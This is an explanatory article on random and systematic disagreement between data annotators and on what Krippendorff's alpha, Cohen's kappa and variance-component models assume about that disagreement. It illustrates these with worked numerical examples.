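# Random and systematic disagreement between annotators, and what single-number reliability measures assume

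## What annotators disagree about, and the two kinds of disagreement

Data annotation means attaching labels to raw material, such as comments, photographs or recordings, to train or test an AI system. The people who do this are called annotators ("coders" in content analysis, "raters" in psychology), and each thing they label is an item. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) counts three types of task as annotation. Labelling means identifying or categorising something, such as drawing a box around each person in an image. Evaluation means judging an item by a rubric or by preference, such as scoring an essay or picking the better of two AI answers. Production means making something new, such as a caption for a video. Some tasks leave little room for opinion, such as identifying who is speaking in a video, while others leave a lot, such as judging what the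 speaker intends.

Plank (2022) notes in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that researchers have observed irreconcilable disagreement between annotators in almost every task in language processing and computer vision.

### How votes become a label

Annotation teams usually have several people label at least some of the same items, because there is no answer key. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) gives the standard reasoning that a team unable to check its labels for correctness can at least check whether repeating the process gives the same result. The team uses different people because one person repeating the task might remember their earlier answers. It tries the guidelines on a sample, revises them until agreement is high enough, and then has a single annotator label the rest.

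Crowdsourced projects often collect several labels for each item and combine them, usually by majority, into an aggregated label. Harvey and colleagues follow others in calling this a "silver label", to distinguish it from a "gold label", which often comes from an expert. Usage varies, though, and Plank also calls the majority label "gold".

Majority voting reduces the effect of random mistakes. If each annotator answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right about 94 percent of the time and a majority of eleven about 99 percent. But suppose nobody makes a mistake, and 40 percent of potential annotators sincerely read the item the other way. Extra votes then only make it more certain that the majority reading wins and the other disappears from the aggregated label. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*,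 warn of this loss where annotators from a particular background consistently disagree with the majority.

Aggregation therefore assumes that each item has one correct label and that departures from it are noise. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, describes that assumption as traditional and increasingly contested. Plank accepts it for questions such as whether an image contains a bird, but rejects it for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. The alternative is to keep the label distribution, which is the share of annotators who chose each label (called a "soft label" in machine learning). Three votes for "toxic" and two against are then recorded as 60/40 rather than as "toxic". This preserves the minority's votes but not the reason for the split, because the result is 60/40 whether the two dissenters were careless or meant their answer.

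### A slip and a standing difference

Two annotators are labelling comments as offensive or not offensive. They disagree about "Nice work, genius", left under a photograph of a collapsed cake. One thinks that mocking a person is offensive even when the words are praise, and the other thinks sarcasm like this is ordinary teasing. This disagreement is systematic, because both would give the same answers next month. They also disagree about a plain insult that both would normally call offensive, because the second annotator is tired and clicks "not offensive". This disagreement is random, because she would label the insult offensive if she saw it in the morning. The dataset records both disagreements identically, as one vote for each label.

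When a tired annotator clicks the wrong label, the result is **random disagreement**, which would not recur if the same annotators labelled the same items again. Differences over sarcasm are **systematic disagreement**, which would recur because it comes from something stable in the annotators, their groups, the items or the instructions.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory of measurement error from survey research to annotation. It uses invented cases of this kind, in which two annotators judge each statement on two occasions, each by their own standard of what is offensive.

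| Statement | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | What lies behind the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're being ridiculous." | offensive, offensive | not, not | The two have different thresholds |
| "Whatever you say, boss." | offensive, offensive | not, not | Both think sarcasm is offensive; annotator 2 keeps missing it |
| "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard." | not, not | offensive, not | Annotator 2 had a passing lapse |
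| "Oh, that's just perfect." | offensive, not | not, offensive | Without context, neither can settle on a reading |

"You're being ridiculous" and "Whatever you say, boss" get the same set of labels from the annotators, and both disagreements are systematic. But on "Whatever you say, boss", annotator 2 is wrong by her own standards. Asking annotators to label an item again distinguishes a stable difference from a passing one, but it doesn't show whether a stable difference comes from a defensible view or a habit of misreading.

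"Oh, that's just perfect" is harder to classify. The two annotators disagree both times, but they swap answers. The individual labels are random, since neither annotator repeats an answer, but the statement may keep dividing people indefinitely. One could then predict that annotators will disagree about it without being able to predict who will give which label.

Plank's term *human label variation* draws a different distinction. It covers cases where several labels for one item are all plausible, and it excludes errors such as slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. Annotator 2's failure to recognize sarcasm therefore produces systematic disagreement but not human label variation, at least if her labels are judged by her own standard.

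### Three meanings of "systematic"

Only some researchers mean that a disagreement recurs when they call it systematic. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) do look at repetition, and propose comparing agreement between annotators with each annotator's agreement with their own earlier labels. They infer differing perspectives when annotators disagree with one another but each stays consistent. They suspect an ambiguous or difficult task, or poor work, when annotators are consistent neither with one another nor with themselves.

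Another definition separates the two kinds of disagreement by whether a learning algorithm could pick up a pattern in them. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta considered data meant for training a classifier and asked whether the disagreement contains a pattern or looks like noise. Their example is the word "Yeah" in transcribed conversation. It may signal agreement, or only that the listener is still paying attention, and an individual coder can easily favour one of those labels throughout. A classifier can learn that preference as readily as it learns anything true about speech. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) likewise distinguish systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which is noise.

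Ivey and colleagues' statistical model assumes that each item has one correct label for each subpopulation of annotators. They call any departure from a subpopulation's label "spam", even if it is an honest mistake. They concede that real groups vary internally and call the assumption a simplification.

Often the three meanings pick out the same cases. Ivey and colleagues cite the finding that conservative annotators are less likely than others to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Such a difference would presumably recur, a model could predict it from the annotator's politics, and it follows a group. Elsewhere they come apart:

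- An annotator holds a settled view of sarcasm that nobody else in her demographic group shares. Her disagreement recurs, and a model with enough of her labels could predict it, but a model that knows only groups has to count it as noise.
- An annotator has a fixed opinion about one peculiar item that resembles nothing else in the dataset. It recurs, and no algorithm could have seen it coming.
- An annotator gets tired late in every session and starts clicking the first option. An algorithm that knows the order of the items could predict this. If she labelled the same items in a different order, the particular disagreements would not come back.

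From here on, "systematic" means recurrent unless the text names one of the other senses. This sense is useful because a team can test for recurrence by asking the same annotators again, without first choosing a model or deciding which groups matter. The test is imperfect because annotators who remember their first answer may repeat a slip, and people change their minds if the gap is long enough.

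### Five sources of trouble

To decide what to do about a recurring disagreement, a team also needs to know its source. Harvey and colleagues sort annotation problems by where they arise, drawing on a review of 132 publications and interviews with members of annotation teams.

| Source | What has gone wrong | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator did not follow the instructions | Retrain annotators, give feedback, or filter them |
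| Ambiguity | The instructions do not contain enough information to fix the label | Improve the instructions or the set of labels |
| Impossibility | The item itself does not contain enough information | Process the data again, or remove the item |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on implicit values, beliefs, opinions or assumptions | Improve the instructions or the set of labels |
| Identity | The annotator is not from the population whose labels the team wanted | Filter annotators |

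The least familiar distinction in the scheme is between ambiguity and impossibility. If the guidelines never say whether to count sarcasm, sarcastic items are ambiguous, and adding a sentence to the guidelines may fix the problem. If a photograph is too blurred to show a plant's species, identifying the species is impossible however the guidelines are written. Harvey and colleagues suggest giving annotators a "cannot be annotated" option to find out which problem a team has. But the boundary is less firm than it looks in the table. Xu and Jurgens observe that the same text can be clear under one formulation of a task and ambiguous under another, so an item that is impossible to classify into three categories may be easy to classify into two.

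None of the five sources corresponds neatly to random or systematic disagreement. Error is the clearest example. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees traced errors to fatigue, which mostly produces scattered slips, and to shortcuts such as judging a text's sentiment from keywords instead of reading it. Errors from such shortcuts are systematic, because a person who labels every text containing "great" as positive will do so again tomorrow. Ambiguous instructions cause systematic disagreement when each annotator settles on their own interpretation, and random disagreement when annotators guess afresh each time. Disagreement from subjectivity tends to be systematic, though someone whose opinion is close to the line between two labels may switch between them.

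Misidentifying the source of disagreement harms annotators as well as the data. Harvey and colleagues cite research by Zhang and others (2025) on annotation managers who often treated all low-agreement labels as errors and rejected the work of large numbers of annotators without paying them. Widespread disagreement is more likely to come from problems with the instructions or the items, in which case new annotators will disagree too.

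Identity differs from the others because it need not involve any disagreement. Suppose a team wants to know which of two answers people prefer, and an AI model supplies the labels. Even if each label matches what a person would have chosen, Harvey and colleagues count this as a fault, because the task was to elicit human preferences and no human expressed one.

### Agreement and correctness

Reliability is the extent to which a labelling process gives the same result when repeated. Validity is the extent to which the labels capture the concept they are meant to capture. Agreement between annotators is evidence of reliability, which Artstein treats as necessary but not sufficient for correct labels. Agreement scores cannot detect an error that all the annotators share. For example, if all five annotators use the keyword shortcut, they will all label "Great, another cancelled train" as positive.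 They will agree perfectly on the wrong label, and will do so again if they repeat the task.

Artstein describes a study by Scott and others in which people read hedged phrases from medical records, such as "possible early pneumonia", and judged how likely the doctor who wrote them thought the condition was. Annotators with medical training gave higher likelihoods than those without it. Artstein thinks the trained annotators were probably closer to what the writers meant, since doctors write these records for other doctors. A team of only lay readers could agree closely and still underestimate the likelihood the writer had in mind for every phrase. Adding some doctors would lower the team's agreement but make its labels more accurate.

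Whether reliability is necessary depends on what the labels are for. If a team wants to know whether a comment breaks a written rule, annotators who cannot agree have not answered the question. But a lasting 60/40 split may be the correct answer if the team wants to know how a population receives the comment. Plank challenges the usual definition of reliable data, which assumes that labels follow a given standard, by asking which standard that would be.

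Klaus Krippendorff, the communication scholar behind the agreement score called Krippendorff's alpha (one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement), divides reliability more finely. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to the agreement measures in a program for coding texts, distinguishes three notions:

- **Stability** concerns one coder over time. It falls when people cannot reproduce their own earlier coding of the same documents.
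- **Replicability** concerns different coders who work independently from the same instructions. It falls when coders are inconsistent with themselves, and also when they interpret the documents or the instructions differently.
- **Accuracy** concerns the match between the labels and a trusted standard. It falls for all of those reasons, and also when coders share a bias.

Krippendorff ranks replicability as stronger evidence than stability but weaker than accuracy. He still recommends measuring replicability, because measuring accuracy requires a trusted standard, which is rarely available and would make most of the coding pointless if it were. The lay readers of medical records could score well on stability and replicability but badly on accuracy.

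Replicability requires that coders not talk to one another about the task, work only from the same written instructions, and be freely replaceable by others with similar qualifications. Teams that recruit close acquaintances, or settle doubtful cases by consensus, get higher agreement, but that agreement no longer indicates whether strangers could reproduce the data. Artstein calls interchangeable annotators an ideal, workable to some extent for very simple tasks. It is hard to see how annotators could be interchangeable on a question such as whether sarcasm is offensive, since a replacement may hold a different opinion.

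By Krippendorff's own account, a measure of replicability counts both a tired annotator's misclick and a disagreement over sarcasm, so a low score could come from either. His *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008) argues that most reliability measures do not distinguish between kinds of disagreement, and proposes a separate measure of each kind for use with alpha. He first proposed such measures for numerical ratings in 1970, and the 2008 paper extends them to unordered categories, such as "offensive" and "not offensive".

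## What the arithmetic of Krippendorff's alpha takes for granted

Alpha, like some other measures, does not separate random from systematic disagreement, because its formula uses the number of annotators who chose each label for an item but not which annotators they were.

Krippendorff's alpha compares two rates of disagreement. Observed disagreement is how often two labels for the same item differ. Expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset, regardless of item, would differ.

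alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Alpha is 1 if annotators never disagree. It is 0 if two labels for the same item differ as often as two labels picked at random from the whole dataset, in which case knowing the item doesn't help you predict its label.

### Calculating alpha step by step

Suppose four annotators, A, B, C and D, each answer yes or no to the same 18 items. All four say yes to six and no to another six. They split two against two on the last six.

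Start with the pairs of annotators within each item. Four annotators form six pairs. On a unanimous item no pair disagrees. On a split item each of the two who said yes disagrees with both who said no, so four of the six pairs disagree, a rate of two-thirds. The average over all 18 items is the observed disagreement:

(12 × 0 + 6 × 2/3) ÷ 18 = 0.222

For the expected disagreement, imagine all 72 labels in a bag, 36 yes and 36 no. Draw one and keep it out. Whichever label it is, 36 of the 71 still in the bag differ from it, so the expected disagreement is 36/71, or 0.507. Then:

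alpha = 1 − 0.222/0.507 = 0.56

That is well below the 0.8 that many researchers look for.

Expected disagreement matters most when one label is much more common than the others. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the example of two observers, Meg and Owen, who mark each of ten items 0 or 1. They agree on six of the ten. But 14 of their 20 labels are 0, so two labels drawn at random from the 20 would differ 44 percent of the time. Meg and Owen differ almost as often, 40 percent of the time, so their alpha is only 0.095.

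Not every annotator has to label every item. Each item counts in proportion to the number of labels it has, but an item with a single label drops out because it has no pair of labels to compare.

A difference function lets alpha count some disagreements more than others. It gives each pair of labels a number, which is 0 for identical labels and larger for worse mismatches. For unordered categories, any mismatch counts as 1. For numerical ratings, the function is the squared difference between the two ratings, so a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 1 and 2. Alpha uses the same weights to calculate both observed and expected disagreement.

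The choice of function can change alpha considerably. Krippendorff's main worked example has four observers, twelve items, labels from 1 to 5 and a few missing labels. Alpha is 0.743 if the labels are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers with equal spacing. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) describes five observers who judged how newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, on a four-step scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when the steps were treated as ordered and 0.48 when the order was ignored, because most disagreements were between neighbouring steps.

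A difference function measures how far apart two labels are, not whether the gap would recur. An annotator who is always one step harsher than her colleagues produces small, systematic disagreements, while one who accidentally clicks "likely winner" instead of "sure loser" produces a large, random one. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, classify AI annotators' errors by both size and source, and object that evaluations usually combine the two into one score.

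Alpha also does not show where in the dataset the disagreement lies. In Krippendorff's twelve-item example, the observers gave one item four different labels. When Hughes (2022) removed that item in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, alpha rose from 0.743 to 0.857, nearly half the distance to perfect agreement.

### Why shuffling the labels changes nothing

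Alpha stays exactly the same if someone takes the labels for an item and deals them out again among the annotators who gave them. The proof needs only the full formula, written in terms of label counts. Let mᵢ be the number of labels on item i, and nᵢ(c) the number of those that are label c. Let n(c) be the number of times c occurs in the whole dataset, N the total number of labels, and d(c,k) the difference function. Then:

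observed disagreement = (1/N) × the sum, over all items, of [the sum over c ≠ k of nᵢ(c) × nᵢ(k) × d(c,k)] ÷ (mᵢ − 1)

expected disagreement = [the sum over c ≠ k of n(c) × n(k) × d(c,k)] ÷ [N × (N − 1)]

For a split item in the example, the inner sum is 2 × 2 for yes-no pairs plus 2 × 2 for no-yes pairs, and dividing by 3 gives 8/3. The six split items add up to 16, and 16/72 is again 0.222. Krippendorff's 2011 guide gives the general formula in this form, and *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for redacting documents, gives the yes-or-no version.

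Shuffling the labels of one item among its annotators leaves every count nᵢ(c) unchanged. The totals n(c) are sums of those counts, so they don't change either. The difference function depends only on the labels themselves and, for ranks, on the totals, so it also stays the same. The observed and expected disagreement are therefore unchanged, and so is alpha. This holds for each item separately, so one can shuffle each item's labels differently without changing alpha.

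Two yeses and two noes can fall among four annotators in six ways. With six split items, that makes 6⁶ = 46,656 different datasets, every one with an alpha of 0.56. Two of them are worth comparing. They are identical on the twelve unanimous items and differ only on the split ones:

| Split item | Camps: A, B, C, D | Mixed: A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, yes, no, no | yes, yes, no, no |
| 2 | yes, yes, no, no | yes, no, yes, no |
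| 3 | yes, yes, no, no | yes, no, no, yes |
| 4 | yes, yes, no, no | no, yes, yes, no |
| 5 | yes, yes, no, no | no, yes, no, yes |
| 6 | yes, yes, no, no | no, no, yes, yes |

In the camps dataset, A and B agree on all 18 items, as do C and D, but A and C agree on only 12 (67 percent). In the mixed dataset, every pair agrees on 14 of the 18 (78 percent). Anyone who saw the camps dataset would suspect that the annotators were following two different rules, because A and B differ from C and D on the same six items. If each of these two-against-two splits were equally likely to fall in any of six ways, the chance that all six splits would be identical is 1 in 7,776.

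The mixed dataset is harder to interpret. Slips on six difficult items might produce it, but so could firm opinions shared by different pairs of annotators. Perhaps A and B both dislike sarcasm, A and C both dislike swearing, and so on. Only asking the annotators again would show which it was.

A team that stores only the number of votes for each label loses information before anyone calculates alpha. In their survey *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), Artstein and Poesio note that such tables omit which coder made each judgment. These tables are enough to calculate alpha and also Fleiss's kappa, a common score for three or more annotators, so shuffling leaves kappa unchanged as well. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated parts, the two scores differed only in the third decimal place.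 In the 18-item example, Fleiss's kappa is 0.556 and alpha is 0.562. The gap arises because alpha's expected disagreement includes a correction for small samples, which is the effect of keeping the first label out of the bag.

### What pairwise kappas add

Cohen's kappa does use the identity of the annotators, though only to a limited extent. It compares two annotators at a time:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

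Kappa calculates expected agreement from each annotator's own label frequencies. In the camps dataset, A says yes to 12 of the 18 items and C says yes to 6. If they answered independently at those rates, both would say yes 2/3 × 1/3 of the time and both would say no 1/3 × 2/3 of the time, so they would agree on 44 percent of items. They actually agree on 67 percent, so kappa is 0.40.

| Pair | Camps: agreement | Camps: kappa | Mixed: agreement | Mixed: kappa |
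|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% | 1.00 | 78% | 0.56 |
| C and D | 100% | 1.00 | 78% | 0.56 |
| A and C | 67% | 0.40 | 78% | 0.56 |
| A and D | 67% | 0.40 | 78% | 0.56 |
| B and C | 67% | 0.40 | 78% | 0.56 |
| B and D | 67% | 0.40 | 78% | 0.56 |
| Average | 78% | 0.60 | 78% | 0.56 |

The averages barely differ, and the small difference appears because A and B say yes more often overall than C and D do. It has little to do with the camps. Suppose instead that A and B say yes to three of the split items and no to the other three, and C and D give the opposite answer each time. The camps are just as rigid, but now everyone says yes to half the items. Kappa between members of opposite camps falls to 0.33, and the average is 0.56, exactly as in the mixed dataset.

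The full list of pairwise values, however, shows the camps. Pairwise alphas would work equally well. In the dataset with camps, they are 1.00 within each camp and 0.35 across camps, while in the mixed dataset every pair has an alpha of 0.57. The average is 0.57 in both. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated scoring of students' answers, reports pairwise alphas for its human raters and treats each rater's score as an equally plausible reference. The list gets unwieldy with many annotators, since four make six pairs and a hundred make 4,950. In a crowdsourced project, many of those pairs may have few or no items in common.

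Hayes and Krippendorff reject Cohen's kappa as a measure of reliability. They argue that it fails one of their requirements, that a good measure should not change when observers are permuted. Swapping the two annotators' names throughout leaves kappa unchanged, so the objection must concern swaps on individual items. An example from Artstein and Poesio shows the effect. Two coders classify 100 utterances as statements or requests for information. They agree on 70. Of the other 30, one coder labels 20 as statements and the other labels the remaining 10 as statements. Kappa is 0.348. It would be 0.341 if the disagreements were split evenly and 0.40 if all 30 went the same way. Alpha is 0.344 in all three cases.

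Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a serious fault, because coders who consistently lean towards different labels get a higher score for it. Artstein and Poesio accept that if observed agreement stays fixed, a bigger difference between the coders' label frequencies raises kappa. But they deny that kappa penalises coders for having similar frequencies, since observed and expected agreement come from the same labels and do not vary independently. On their account, kappa uses the agreement expected by chance between these two coders, while alpha uses the agreement expected by chance between arbitrary coders.

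### One value per item, and everything else is error

Alpha is closely related to the intraclass correlation, the correlation between two measurements of the same thing. This relationship shows what we must assume for alpha to estimate a definite property of a population.

If the labels are numbers and the difference function is the squared gap, observed disagreement is twice the variance within items and expected disagreement is twice the variance of the whole dataset. The factors of two cancel, so alpha is one minus the ratio of the variance within items to the total variance. The same is true of yes-or-no answers coded as 1 and 0, because the squared gap is then 1 for any mismatch. In the 18-item example, the variance within items is 0.111 and the total variance is 0.254, so the ratio is 0.438 and alpha is again 0.56.

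Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, a paper introducing software for the calculation, derives this version of alpha from a one-way model, which statisticians variously describe as random-effects or mixed-effects:

label = overall average + item effect + error

The item effect is how far an item lies above or below the overall average, and every label for that item shares it. Errors are independent of one another and of the item effects. Under these assumptions the correlation between two labels for the same item is:

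alpha = variance of item effects ÷ (variance of item effects + variance of errors)

The model is "one-way" because items are its only source of variation apart from error. Each item has one target value, the overall average plus the item effect, and any difference between a label and that target is error. The model has no term for the annotator, so it makes no difference which annotator supplied a label. The error variance therefore includes an annotator's habitual harshness, an unusual reading of one item and a misclick. Models with annotator effects split this variance into separate components.

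Both example datasets meet the requirement of a single target, but the camps dataset violates the assumption of independent errors. On every split item, A and B are half a point above the item's average and C and D are half a point below it, so A's "error" determines everyone else's. In the mixed dataset, each annotator is above the average on three split items and below it on three. The error variance is 0.111 in both datasets.

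In the model, the target value is the average answer that a population of annotators would give, which is not necessarily the correct answer. If half of a population sincerely thinks a joke is offensive and half does not, the joke's target value is 0.5 (with "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0), an answer no annotator can give. Every honest "yes" is then half a point above the target and every honest "no" half a point below it. Nothing in the model favours either group, but the difference between them counts as error.

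One can calculate alpha without accepting any of this, and for many datasets the model is at best an analogy. Hughes (2022) notes that when the labels are categories that either match or don't, nobody can say precisely what population quantity alpha estimates. Hughes also finds that alpha tends to be too low in small samples. In simulations with numerical data, the bias reached nearly 10 percent with 16 items and 4 coders, and about 30 percent with 4 items and 16 coders. The effect is mild in the 18-item example, where the standard estimate of the intraclass correlation is 0.57. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* used the squared-gap version of alpha for its human raters and found that intraclass correlations generally agreed with it, as the algebra implies they should.

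### What a negative alpha means

Many descriptions of alpha mention systematic disagreement only when explaining negative values. *RedactionBench* does this, as does *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which compares AI-generated labels with human ones. *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), a study of how people annotate narratives as graphs, adds that the likely cause is poorly instructed annotators. Annotators can also disagree systematically when alpha is positive, which readers of these descriptions may overlook.

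Alpha can be high even when all the disagreement is systematic. In the camps dataset, every disagreement follows the same division between annotators, and alpha is 0.56. If the same four people agreed on 594 items (half yes, half no) and split into the same camps on six more, alpha would be about 0.99, and every disagreement would still be between the camps.

A negative alpha means that two labels for the same item differ more often than two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. Alpha is lowest, close to −1, when there are two annotators and they always give opposite answers. As the number of annotators grows, the lowest possible value moves towards zero, because annotators on the same side agree with one another. With four annotators split two against two on every item, and yes and no equally common overall, alpha is about −0.3. With a hundred annotators in two opposed groups of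 fifty, it is about −0.01. Most readers would take that score to mean that the annotators were guessing, although their disagreement is almost as systematic as disagreement can be.

Alpha can also be negative by chance. If two people label ten items yes or no by tossing coins, alpha is negative nearly half the time. Krippendorff's 2011 guide lists both sampling error and systematic disagreement next to alpha's range. Because shuffling an item's labels among annotators never changes alpha, a negative value is no better than a positive one at showing who disagrees with whom.

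*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists as a drawback of Krippendorff's alpha that its value, high or low, does not distinguish systematic bias from random effects.

### Krippendorff's reply

Alpha concerns replicability, which is whether other people following the same instructions would produce the same data. Its formula contains no answer key and gives no label special status, so Krippendorff has a good answer to anyone who says that alpha assumes a single correct label for each item and counts every other label as a mistake. Hayes and Krippendorff want a measure that ignores the observers' identities because who did the work should not matter to anyone who later uses the data.

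From that standpoint, it is reasonable for the two example datasets to have the same score. If two of the four annotators, chosen at random, label a random item, their labels will differ 22 percent of the time in either dataset. For a researcher who needs labels that do not depend on who was working that day, a lasting difference of opinion is as serious as a lapse of attention. Hayes and Krippendorff say that systematic disagreements are evidence of unreliability. Alpha counts them in full, whereas kappa discounts part of them when the annotators favor different labels.

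The reply is strongest when a different annotator may label each item, and weaker for the common practice, which Artstein described, of measuring agreement on a sample and then having one person label the rest. In the camps dataset, A or B working alone would report that 67 percent of the items are yeses, and C or D would report 33 percent. In the mixed dataset, any of the four would report 50 percent. Alpha and the expected number of changed labels are the same for both datasets, but the camps are a much bigger problem for a researcher who wants to know how common the yeses are.

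Krippendorff recognized this kind of problem and therefore proposed separate measures of systematic and random disagreement. *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* gives two reasons for them. They help researchers write better coding instructions, and they show which kinds of error researchers face if they use imperfect data.

With numerical ratings, a standard identity shows how one can begin to separate a consistent lean from the rest. For two annotators who rate the same items:

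average squared difference = (difference between their average ratings)² + variance of their differences

The disagreement is all in the lean if one annotator is always exactly one point higher, and all in the variance if each is one point higher equally often. But a stable disagreement can also be counted as variance. In the camps dataset, the average squared difference between A and C is 0.333, and the lean accounts for only 0.111 of it, although they take opposite sides on every split item for what looks like the same reason. If the camps swapped sides on half of the split items, the lean would disappear, but the annotators would still be divided into the same camps.

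Unordered categories are harder still, because they have no average to subtract. One has to look at which label each annotator chose where they disagreed, as with the 20 and 10 disagreements over statements and requests. Even a perfect account of such patterns from a single round of labelling would not show whether they would recur.

Krippendorff's reply is also partly philosophical. Krippendorff (2004), in *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data*, calls it a major mistake to think that texts have inherent meanings. In his view, readers supply the meaning when they connect what they read to the categories of a research question. He is equally critical of analysts who treat their own categories as self-evident and never ask whether another reader would arrive at them. Given these views, it would be odd to accuse him of believing that each text comes with a correct label,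 since agreement matters to him because there is no such label to consult.

### What alpha still assumes about a right answer

The same 2004 paper extends alpha to passages with several interpretations. Coders mark stretches of a text and may assign any number of categories to each, so that one remark can count as both a joke and an insult. The calculation compares the coders' markings separately within each category, adds up the disagreements and takes the ratio:

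alpha = 1 − (sum of observed disagreements over categories ÷ sum of expected disagreements over categories)

This does allow for ambiguity. If every coder marks the remark as both a joke and an insult, agreement is perfect. But if half mark it only as a joke and half only as an insult, they disagree, even if both readings are defensible and each coder would give the same answer every time. Krippendorff explicitly requires that other researchers be able to replicate multiple interpretations.

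Krippendorff's later guide to ATLAS.ti narrows the concession further. It allows several codes for one passage when they belong to independent subjects, such as who is speaking and what emotion they express. The measure of difference between two coders' sets of codes is zero only when the sets are identical. Codes within one subject should be mutually exclusive, and the guide attributes double coding to carelessness, uncertainty or ambiguous instructions. So an annotator who thinks a comment is offensive on one reading and harmless on another has to choose one, unless the team has redesigned its categories to record both.

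Alpha assumes that, ideally, all annotators would give an item the same answer or, in the extended version, the same set of answers. It does not assume that any label is true, that the majority is right, or that the shared answer existed before anyone read the item. Disagreement lowers alpha by the same amount whether or not it reflects a permanent difference within the population.

Suppose that half the items in a dataset would get a yes from 80 percent of a large population, the other half would get a yes from 20 percent, and nobody would ever change an answer. Alpha would be about 0.36. But if each item went to two separate random panels of 100 people, the shares of yes answers from the two panels would correlate at about 0.98. The shares are highly replicable even though the individual labels are not. Hayes and Krippendorff accept that a different statistic, Cronbach's alpha, is appropriate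 for judging the reliability of an average across observers, but they reject it as a measure of reliability for judgments because it does not show how far individual observers agree.

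## Statistical models that split disagreement into parts

The model behind alpha combines annotators' habitual harshness, settled opinions and misclicks into a single error term. Models with more terms can separate these sources of disagreement, but only if the data contain the necessary comparisons.

### From true scores to variance components

Chew and colleagues start from classical test theory, in which psychologists treat each answer as a true value plus an error:

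observed answer = true value + error

Suppose a survey asks a woman twice how much television she watched per day last week. She watched three hours, but answers two the first time and four the second. Only the error changes, because the true value is three both times. Classical test theory defines reliability as the share of the variance in answers that comes from real differences in how much people watch.

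In annotation, the true value is a property of the item rather than the annotator, so differences between annotators are a possible source of error. Generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory, splits the error into several sources and estimates a variance component for each. A team can also use these estimates to predict how much adding items or annotators would reduce the error.

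*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) applies this method to a benchmark in which three people rated the emojis that AI models produced for 290 sentences. Differences in how harshly the annotators rated overall accounted for 29.1 percent of the variance from random sources, and differences between sentences for 7.3 percent. Another 22.9 percent came from particular annotators reacting differently to particular sentences, and 32.6 percent was residual. The benchmark was meant to compare the models, but the choice of model accounted for only 0.7 percent of the total variation. Dropping one annotator changed the top-ranked model in two of the three possible cases, and one model ranged from first place to last.

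Rating more sentences would not have helped much. When a team averages ratings over items and annotators, the error in the average includes these two terms:

annotator variance ÷ number of annotators

item-by-annotator variance ÷ (number of items × number of annotators)

Adding items shrinks only the item-by-annotator term. With three annotators, a third of the annotator variance remains no matter how many sentences they rate. *Two Emojis of Difference* calculates that the benchmark would need 27 annotators to reach 0.8 on the usual reliability scale from 0 to 1, and 70 to reach 0.9. With three annotators, it would reach neither level even with 500,000 sentences.

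The residual is the variation that the model's other terms don't explain. Unless annotators rate the same emojis twice, it includes their lasting reactions to particular emojis as well as one-off mistakes.

### The model of Chew and colleagues

Chew and colleagues divide a label into four parts. For annotator i, item j and occasion t:

label = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

- μⱼ is the item's shared value, or true label.
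- βⱼ is the item's difficulty, which affects everyone who labels it.
- ρᵢ is a stable tendency of the annotator, such as carelessness or a lack of expertise.
- σᵢⱼₜ is momentary noise, such as a lapse when the annotator is tired.

Invented examples of annotators judging whether claims are true illustrate the parts. One annotator, who has medical knowledge, twice marks as true the claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures, and another twice marks it as false. This consistent difference between the annotators belongs to ρ. If an annotator marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is" as true on one occasion and false on another, that inconsistency within one annotator belongs to σ.

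Category labels can't be added, so for categories the sum describes an annotator's underlying propensity to choose the correct label, and a curve converts it into a probability. With the commonly used logistic curve, each part of the sum multiplies the odds of a correct label. If a typical annotator labels a typical item correctly 90 percent of the time, her odds are 9 to 1. A hard item that cuts the odds to a third brings her down to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. A careless annotator whose odds are a third of hers also scores 75 percent on the typical item. On the hard item, the careless annotator's odds are 1 to 1, or 50 percent. The same carelessness therefore lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points on the typical item and 25 on the hard one.

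This version assumes one true label per item. For questions such as whether a comment is offensive, Chew and colleagues let each annotator have a true label of their own:

annotator i's own truth for item j = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

Here δᵢⱼ, the stable personal reading, is how far this annotator's settled view of this item departs from the shared view. Difficulty, stable tendencies and momentary noise can still stop annotators from expressing their own view. If two annotators both consider sarcasm offensive, but one keeps missing it and the other spots it, they have the same δ but different ρ.

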